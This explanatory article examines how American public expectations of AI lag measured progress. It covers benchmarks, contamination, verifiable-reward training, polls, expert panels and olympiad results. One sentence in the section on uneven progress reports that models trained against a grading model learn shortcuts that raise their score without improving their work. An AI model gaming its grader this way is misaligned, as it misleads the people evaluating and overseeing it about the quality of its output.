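# Areas where public expectations of AI lag measured progress

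## What it means for expectations to lag behind measured progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly at competition mathematics, software engineering, graduate-level science questions, translation and the prediction of protein structures. Many people outside these fields have not noticed, or noticed late. An expectation lag is the gap between what lay people believe AI can do, or forecast it will do, and what measurements show. A lay person here is anyone who does not work in the field in question, so a mathematician is a lay person when the subject is proteins.

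People can also expect more of AI than it can do, in which case the lag is negative. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a public that knows little about AI technologies yet often holds inflated expectations of them, partly because of optimistic portrayals in news and entertainment.

### Belief, forecast and awareness

Surveys and commentators often fail to distinguish three kinds of "expectation": a belief about the present ("no AI can translate a novel well"), a forecast ("one will by 2040"), and awareness of a particular result. A person's beliefs can easily differ from what the results they have heard of would suggest. Someone who has never heard of an AI system earning a medal-level score at a mathematics olympiad may still assume that computers are good at mathematics, because calculators are. Someone else may have read the headline and dismissed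 it as marketing.

Survey wording determines which of these a study measures. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts on statements beginning "In 10 years, AI…". Participants rated how likely each statement was, and the study converted their ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%. For the statement that AI "can optimize itself", the experts averaged 58% and the public 45%. These ratings are forecasts, so they do not show what either group thought AI could do at the time. The 13-point gap is an expectation lag only if one assumes that the experts will be right.

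### Two ways to calculate a lag

A belief about the present gives a lag in points, and a forecast gives a lag in years:

- lag in points = measured level − believed level
- lag in years = forecast date − actual date

In an invented example, the best AI system in 2026 solves 85 of 100 chemistry problems, and lay people guess, on average, that it solves 40. The lag is 45 points. Lag can also be measured in years. If a 2021 poll had asked when AI would first solve 85 of the problems, and the median answer was 2038, the lag would be 12 years, because AI reached that score in 2026. A respondent who answered 2023 would have a lag of −3 years, having expected the result too early.

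A lag in points does not convert to a fixed number of years. A 45-point lag may amount to a year or two of progress where scores rise fast, or decades where they rise slowly. A lag in years can be calculated exactly only after the event has happened, and it can't be calculated for respondents who answer "never". Awareness questions measure the share of people who have heard of a result, which gives neither kind of lag.

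### Where the measured level comes from

The measured level usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

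Most of the trouble arises when researchers use performance on a task to draw conclusions about the broader phenomenon it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding tools. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Even a good exam can mislead when researchers reuse it. For example, a contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles awkward ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, have errors in their answer keys, which puts the realistic maximum score somewhat below 100%.

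A benchmark percentage means little without a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people gets on the same benchmark. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research group Epoch AI, shows how much that baseline depends on the choice of group and scoring. Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to MIT, split them into eight teams, and gave them four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions from its FrontierMath benchmark. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that others have since overtaken, scored 22%, which is above the team average but below the combined score. Epoch AI then reweighted the questions to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, which raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%. It was right to distrust this adjustment,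 because the same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%.

Human scores depend on test conditions, even when the people and the questions stay the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about images, varying how long they saw each image and whether they read the question beforehand. Their accuracy was 67% after seeing an image for 80 milliseconds and 81% when they knew the question and took their time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second. The same team audited 101 published benchmarks of this type and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one of the rest stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they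 had. A claim that AI has reached "human level" is hard to interpret without those details.

### Saturation and contamination

Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is then

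S = exp(−R²)

and it approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. For a test of 1,000 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, their formula gives about 0.89. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Scores can also bunch together far below the maximum, because all current models are stuck on the same questions. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and the index alone cannot distinguish it from saturation.

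Saturation limits how large an expectation lag the subtraction can measure. In the invented chemistry example, once AI solves all 100 problems, the lag in points cannot grow further, however much better the systems become at chemistry.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, raises the measured level. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: developers collect the benchmark's own files from the web, collect blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its problems, collect practice sets that resemble it, or add the questions on purpose to raise a score. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, estimated the effect by comparing scores on original questions with scores on paraphrases, since a model that has memorised a question does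 worse when the wording changes. In models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked test questions, the inflation averaged about 19 points. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average gain of 10.8 points across six benchmarks from a similar experiment.

Inflation of 19 points would cut the hypothetical lag from 45 points to 26. That is close to a worst case, because the leaks in these experiments were deliberate and heavy. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing barely changed the ranking of 47 publicly released models, all now old, with a correlation of 0.997. Contamination is therefore a bigger problem for measuring how far AI has progressed, which an expectation lag depends on, than for ranking models.

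### Why some abilities improve faster than others

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from a training method called reinforcement learning, applied to checkable tasks. A program can mark the result of such a task right or wrong, as with a sum that has one answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Developers long relied on examples of human work for models to imitate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the newer method, describes checking the model's final answer instead of showing it how to get there. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the kinds of attempt that ended correctly more likely.

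Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the details for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt received a reward r, and its weight A in training was its distance from the group's average:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The correct attempts then get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The model had no human-written reasoning to copy, but during training its average score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Within a year, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025), it had become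 a standard major stage of training.

An observer who looks only for finished successes will miss gradual progress until a model fully succeeds. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* examines how well successive models could reproduce an experiment in code. Under pass-or-fail marking, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. A checklist of 14 requirements showed improvement from GPT-3.5 onward, three years earlier. Partial credit can also help in training. If a model makes 16 attempts at a question and all of them fail under pass-or-fail marking, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

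Many tasks are hard to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a sudoku takes much less time to check than to solve, while checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and the benefits of a new diet take years to establish. Wei proposes that a task is easier to train AI on the more people agree about what a good solution is, the more quickly and cheaply a program can check many solutions, the less noise there is in the check, and the more finely it can rank solutions. Wei calls this a law and supports it by observing that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so this evidence comes from a selected sample. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, concludes from the same selection that scores climb steeply because benchmarks cover the part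 of the work that can be checked, and that they therefore overstate how well the systems do the rest.

Guo and colleagues ran into this limit with writing. They had no reliable rule for grading it, and when a second model does the grading, the model in training tends to learn shortcuts that raise its score without improving its work.

The unevenness is a tendency with exceptions. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of one small model in different ways. One copy, trained on mathematics with an automatic checker, improved from 71.6% to 79.8% on a mathematics test but reached only 29.9% on a test of open-ended conversation. Another, trained on ordinary chat requests with a grading model that had learned human preferences, scored 79.2% and 61.2% on the same two tests. So skill at checkable tasks can grow without a checker, at least at this scale, while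 conversation gained much less from the checker than from the grading model. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that scores rose more on non-numerical business questions (36.2 points) than on numerical ones (30.4 points) across four generations of models.

### Capability, reliability, cost and use

A benchmark score is mostly evidence of what a system can do, not of whether it does so every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser) on the same task repeatedly. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the others scores 1, while an agent that solves each of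 the 100 tasks half the time scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but users can learn which tasks to give only the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months.

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, but it solved only four of the same problems both times. Models are also limited to shorter tasks when the required success rate is higher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in 2025 could complete software tasks of about two and a half hours 50% of the time, but only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes 80% of the time.

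Cost is the money and computing time needed to finish a task, plus the hours a person spends checking the result. Use is how widely people have adopted a system in their work, and it can trail capability for years or catch up in months. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of that rise may reflect more authors disclosing their use of AI, rather than more authors using it.

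A manager who refuses to let an AI agent change a live database unsupervised may be right about the agent's reliability, but would be wrong to conclude that it cannot write the code. Survey respondents asked whether AI is "good at" something must decide for themselves whether the question is about reliability or capability.

### The five areas

Competition mathematics, software engineering, graduate-level science questions, machine translation and protein structure prediction make a useful set because they differ in who uses the systems and who can judge the output.

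| Area | Main users | Who can judge the output |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Students, mathematicians, AI developers | Anyone with the answer key; for proofs, trained mathematicians |
| Software engineering | Programmers, and some people who cannot program | Anyone can see whether an app runs; programmers can judge the code |
| Graduate-level science questions | Students and researchers | Specialists in the discipline |
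| Machine translation | Almost anyone | People who read both languages |
| Protein structure prediction | Biologists and drug developers | Structural biologists with laboratory data |

Translation is unusual because millions of lay people use it, but most of them cannot read one of the two languages, which makes the results hard for them to judge. Lay people do not use protein systems and have no way to judge them. There is little direct polling on science questions or protein structure. The public expected a great deal of translation, so expectations there may lag measured progress only slightly, or may even have run ahead of it.

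## What polls and forecasts show about public expectations

Much of the direct evidence on what lay people expect from AI comes from the United States, where pollsters have asked about translation, software and scientific research but rarely about mathematics or proteins. They mostly ask for forecasts, which are hard to score before the forecast date, though a few of their questions are about what AI can already do.

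### Forecasts for specific tasks

The YouGov poll *Views on AI* (2023) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 1 and 5 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Respondents rated how capable AI would be "a decade from now" compared with "people who do these things professionally". Each person rated a random 15 of 30 tasks, so roughly 1,000 people rated each task.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
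|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55% | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| Creating software | 42% | 24% | 17% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 37% | 20% | 28% | 16% |
| Conducting scientific research | 36% | 22% | 27% | 15% |
| Writing novels | 19% | 20% | 42% | 19% |
| Conducting therapy | 16% | 19% | 46% | 19% |
| Providing child care or elder care | 12% | 17% | 55% | 15% |

These figures add up rounded categories, which is why YouGov's own article gives 43% for software.

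On its own, the first column makes the public look more sceptical than it was, because it counts only respondents who expected AI to be better than professionals. For research, 36% expected this and another 22% expected AI to match professionals. Counting both groups, 75% of respondents expected AI to match or beat professionals at translation, 66% at software and 58% at research. Only 17% thought AI would still be worse than professional programmers in 2033.

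The poll measures how many people expect AI to pass a threshold, not how good they think it will be, so it can't show the size of the lag in points. Scoring the answers before 2033 would also bias the result. A forecast that AI will still be worse than professionals in 2033 can be proven wrong as soon as AI catches up, but a forecast that it will be better can't be proven wrong until 2033, so the only errors found early would be from people who expected too little.

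Respondents distinguished sharply between technical work and work that involves care or feeling, which may be partly because of what they think such work requires. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel, to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. The researchers were asked about the same abilities, and a majority did not agree on any of them. Most of the survey is about whether AI can feel, so it offers little evidence about what people expect AI to be able to do.

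### Two years with little movement

YouGov asked new samples the ten-year question in March 2024 (1,145 adults; *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024) and August 2025 (1,122 adults; *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The 2025 poll also asked how capable AI was "now". The table shows the share who said AI would be, or already was, better than professionals.

| Task | In ten years (June 2023) | In ten years (March 2024) | In ten years (August 2025) | Already (August 2025) |
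|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55% | 57% | 57% | 42% |
| Creating software | 42% | 44% | 44% | 29% |
| Conducting scientific research | 36% | 33% | 34% | 24% |
| Conducting therapy | 16% | 11% | 16% | 11% |

With samples of this size, a change of less than about five points between two polls could easily be chance. Expectations for translation, software and research were therefore effectively flat over two years, even as the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 42% to 30%. "A decade from now" also meant 2033 in the first poll and 2035 in the last, so someone who had always expected AI to overtake programmers in 2034 would have switched from "worse" or "equal" to "better" without changing their forecast. The flat results therefore suggest that, if anything, people came to expect these advances slightly later.

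The public's beliefs about current AI are harder to fault. In August 2025, 29% of respondents said that AI was already better than professionals at creating software, 24% said it was about equal, 27% said it was worse and 20% were unsure. The best models of that year failed half the time on software tasks of about two and a half hours. Respondents who rated professionals above AI therefore had good reason to, especially if they took the question to be about finishing whole projects unsupervised.

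Expectations differed widely by income and age. In the 2025 poll, 61% of people with family incomes of $100,000 or more expected AI to beat professional programmers within a decade, against 40% of those with incomes below $50,000. The gap was similar in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, 52% expected AI to beat programmers, against 33% of those under 30. Older respondents also had higher expectations for translation (65% against 43%) and scientific research (41% against 23%).

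### Why "thinking" is a poor substitute for ability

Between 16 and 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults a broader question, whether AI can currently think better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Compared with the average college professor, 30% said better and 29% said worse. For the average computer programmer, "better" led by two points. The poll's margin of error is about four points, so these leads could all be due to sampling error.

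People's views on whether AI thinks can differ from their expectations of how well it performs tasks. For example, someone can believe that a chess program does not think at all and still expect it to win every game. The pattern of answers suggests that many respondents were not rating AI on a scale of ability. If they had been, AI's lead should have been much smaller over a professor than over the average person, but it was only three points smaller. 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% said the same of Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans were partly judging the people in the comparison, since each group rated AI more highly against members of the other party than against members of their own.

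Three other questions in the poll, taken in the summer of 2026, were more directly about ability. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% of Americans said AI was better than people in general and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, only 33% said it was better and 28% said it was worse. On creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. Respondents may have had different things in mind for "complex reasoning", such as a proof, a legal dispute or a family quarrel, and their answers could reasonably depend on which.

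Frequent AI users were more likely than people who rarely or never used it to rate AI above humans on all three kinds of question. Experience may correct low expectations, or people who already think well of AI may use it more. In the 2025 figures, however, adults under 30 used AI tools more often than those over 65 but expected less of them.

### Asking experts and lay people the same questions

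Finding out whether lay people expect less of AI than specialists do requires polling both groups. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks both the same questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's launch paper, describes its subject as what experts and the public believe about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects.

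The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A separate group consists of 60 superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

The 1,400 lay members are a less natural sample. Most had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweighted their answers to represent the United States. Reweighting gives each person a weight equal to

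weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If people over 65 made up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, for example, each of their answers would count twice. This weighting corrects for the characteristics used to set the weights, but not for people's willingness to fill in long surveys about AI. Willing people probably follow the news more closely than most, in which case the panel understates the gap between experts and the wider public.

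The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compares the median forecasts of the public and experts over the first three waves of questions. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%, and in 9% the difference was not statistically significant (figures are rounded). The institute revised the announcement after critics found an error in how it had framed and reported one question. That error is unlikely to account for the overall result, which draws on dozens of forecasts.

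Several of the individual forecasts are far apart:

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, end of 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 15% | 25% |
| Average probability that AI matters at least as much as electricity or cars, 2040 | 43% | 63% |

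None of these four is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The number of driverless taxi trips depends on regulators, insurers and the price of the cars as well as on how well AI drives, so a lay person who expects slow adoption may still have an accurate idea of the technology. The superforecasters' median for driverless trips was 8%, below the public's, but their forecast for AI-discovered drugs was 45%, above the public's. Overall, they predicted less progress than the experts in only 26% of forecasts, so the public's lower expectations don't just reflect the caution that good forecasters show.

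The two groups' forecasts also overlap heavily. The institute calculates that a randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. Many members of the public therefore expect faster progress than many experts do. The 71% figure measures how often the medians differ in one direction, however small the difference.

Measuring the public against experts will also understate how far public expectations lag wherever the experts lag as well. In 2025, experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance at 30% or lower. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture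 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes a flood of AI results that has upended the profession.

### How far views moved between the first and eighth waves

LEAP can also show whether people revise their views. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist spread 100% of probability over the levels, which gives an expected level:

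expected level = sum of (level × probability of that level)

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels, and the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

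The superforecasters are the more informative comparison because they were not selected for AI expertise and began much nearer to the public, yet they moved more than five times as far as the public did. Most individuals in any group moved little, however, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The scale measures impact on society, so a lay person could have noticed every new result in those nine months and still seen no reason to expect a bigger effect by 2040.

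### Forecasters who follow the field

People who follow AI closely have done better at predicting benchmark scores, at least over one year. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people surveyed by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. These forecasters were among the people most inclined to expect fast progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

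| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues in Python | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

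On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline that human experts set. The other four scores are percentages, so subtracting the forecast from the result gives the lag in points. The lag was −7 for SWE-bench Verified, 20 for Cybench, 13 for OSWorld and about 1 for FrontierMath, an average of roughly 7. Even this enthusiastic group slightly underestimated progress overall, although it overestimated progress in software engineering.

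OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%, which made the direction of progress obvious to forecasters. However, AI Digest updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after releasing it, so some people saw outdated scores when they answered. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

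The forecasters judged the speed of AI progress fairly well, but they were less accurate outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

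This record is not directly comparable with the YouGov polls. Epoch AI reviewed one-year forecasts of specific benchmark scores by volunteers who had seen the recent trend, while YouGov asked ordinary adults for a ten-year judgement about whole professions. Nobody gave the AI Digest questions to a sample of the public, so the results show that people who follow AI closely could forecast benchmarks well, but not how badly lay people would have done.

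### The evidence in each area

These polls sampled American adults, and LEAP weights its lay members to match the United States, so the figures describe only American expectations. The evidence for a lag is strongest in software engineering. The ten-year forecasts stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, and LEAP's lay members put the date when AI can reliably do eight-hour software tasks seven years later than its experts did. The two sources used different samples and questions, but both suggest a lag. But in 2023, two-thirds of Americans already expected AI to match or beat professional programmers, so the lag is mostly in how soon they expect it to happen.

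The direct evidence on mathematics is limited but fairly clear. Only 6% of LEAP's lay members, against 23% of its experts, expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. YouGov's 30 tasks included no mathematics. On 21 November 2026, the day after Yates's article appeared, YouGov asked Americans in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) whether AI will be able to solve problems that "the best human mathematicians can't". The announcement about the Riemann hypothesis was already out, but the question was in the future tense, and a "yes" does not show whether the respondent had heard of the announcement. To measure awareness, a pollster would have to ask about a specific result by name.

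Pollsters ask about abilities that are easier or harder than answering graduate-level science questions. Such questions take more than the "factual knowledge" on which Americans rate AI highly, and much less than the "scientific research" on which they rate it lower. The research company Public First found that 29% of Americans thought AI would be able to produce a new scientific discovery within ten years, but this also concerns research. In the same poll, only 27% thought AI would be able to diagnose a medical issue within ten years, whereas 37% of YouGov's 2023 respondents expected it to diagnose better than professionals. More people should have agreed with the Public First statement about diagnosis, since it is the weaker claim. Different samples and dates may explain some of the gap, but the format of the question probably matters a great deal. The evidence for a lag in this area is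 therefore weak.

The polls give little evidence that public expectations of AI translation lag. Translation came top of YouGov's list every time, and in August 2025 42% of Americans believed that AI already translated better than professionals, while another 23% thought it was about as good. Some of them may have expected too much. People are also relatively willing to rely on AI translation. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. Of the healthcare tasks it covered, translating for patients was the one that most people were open to AI doing, with or without human review. This willingness does not necessarily mean that people think AI translates well, since a patient may accept a mediocre translation when no interpreter is available.

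YouGov's task lists do not include protein structure prediction. LEAP's forecast about AI-discovered drugs is a poor substitute because drug sales in 2040 depend on clinical trials, approvals and prices. A lay person could know that AI predicts protein structures well and still expect few new medicines from it. Most lay people may also have no expectation about protein structures for a poll to record.

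## Competition mathematics

Pollsters have rarely asked the public about AI and mathematics, but forecasters have made dated predictions about how AI would perform on two tests: the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and FrontierMath, a benchmark that professional mathematicians wrote to challenge AI. AI systems now score at or near the maximum on the IMO and on FrontierMath's hardest problems, which most of those forecasters expected to happen much later.

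### How the olympiad works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20, who work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. They write a proof for each problem, which human experts mark from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42.

According to Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest, some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Markers give partial credit sparingly. Each day has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The easy ones, problems 1 and 4, may be routine for a good mathematics undergraduate, while the hard ones, problems 3 and 6, are sometimes very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

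Roughly the top 8% of contestants receive gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the cut-offs depend on how the contestants did that year. In three of the ten contests before 2025, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the other seven it took five. This makes medals a poor measure of AI. If a year's problems are hard for teenagers and easy for machines, an AI system can reach gold without having improved since the year before.

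### From silver to full marks

| Year | System | Time | Solved | Score | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Up to three days | 4 of 6 | 28 | Two former IMO gold medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 4.5 hours a day | 5 of 6 | 35 | IMO graders |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 4.5 hours a day | 5 of 6 | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
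| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | Fixed limit | 6 of 6 | 42 | IMO graders |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | Fixed limit | 6 of 6 | 42 | IMO graders |

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry was a pair of specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the one geometry problem and AlphaProof solved three others. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and people first had to translate the problems into Lean. Together the systems scored 28, one point below the gold cut-off.

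AlphaProof's solutions included one to problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. Epoch AI examined this solution and was not very impressed. The problem asks for a proof that any function with one given property also has another. People solve it by proving general facts about such functions, for example that they never take the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly to build a long case-by-case proof, which was valid but tedious and unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide. It failed on problems 3 and 5, both about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Neither seemed to have a brute-force solution.

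The two 2025 entries were a different kind of system, large language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. Both scored 35, exactly the gold cut-off. Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025-by-2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. Problem 6 is a combinatorics problem, and AlphaProof had also failed on combinatorics a year earlier.

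Google had the IMO's graders mark its proofs, and Dawn quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying the graders found most of them "easy to follow". OpenAI chose its own graders, which is weaker evidence, but it published the proofs for anyone to check. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies disclosed so little about how the models worked. Proofs in ordinary language are also harder to verify than Lean proofs, because a person has to read them.

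Specialists had reason to expect a gold-level score, but not from a language model. Just before the contest, Epoch AI's preview had given an AlphaProof-like system a 70% chance of gold. It gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would either solve problem 3 or problem 6 or find a truly creative solution. Both language models then solved problem 3. A reader who saw only that "AI won gold" would have missed that the systems were language models.

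In July 2026 the contest moved to Shanghai, with 117 teams and 666 contestants, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants got full marks, and so did the two Chinese AI systems. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their proofs to the organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, said its rules for the test prohibited human help. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, described the company's model as the lightest of a family of three, still in beta.

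Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a score of 42 out of 42 for each. The test was informal, but the best systems now score at or near the maximum on the olympiad.

### Forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) examines forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts made between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had known answers, including four about AI scores on particular tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

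| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems with short answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A probability of 2.3% is about 1 in 43, and 8.6% is about 1 in 12. Even good forecasters will sometimes see a 1-in-43 event happen, so the olympiad result alone would not show that they had misjudged AI. But all four results were higher than they expected, which is harder to put down to luck. Progress in large language models drove all four results, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

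The forecasters overestimated green technology by a wide margin, so they were not simply sceptical about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' larger errors on the four AI tests do not reflect worse forecasting in general.

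Most of the superforecasters count as lay people on this question, though unusually careful ones. The institute also tested a sample of educated members of the public, whose overall accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant's, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. This figure measures the size of their errors across many subjects, not whether they expected too much or too little of AI.

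### What lay people expected on FrontierMath

FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its first 300 problems. Tier 1 is about as hard as the olympiad or an advanced undergraduate course, Tier 2 requires graduate-level knowledge, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers mostly wrote these by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into one question.

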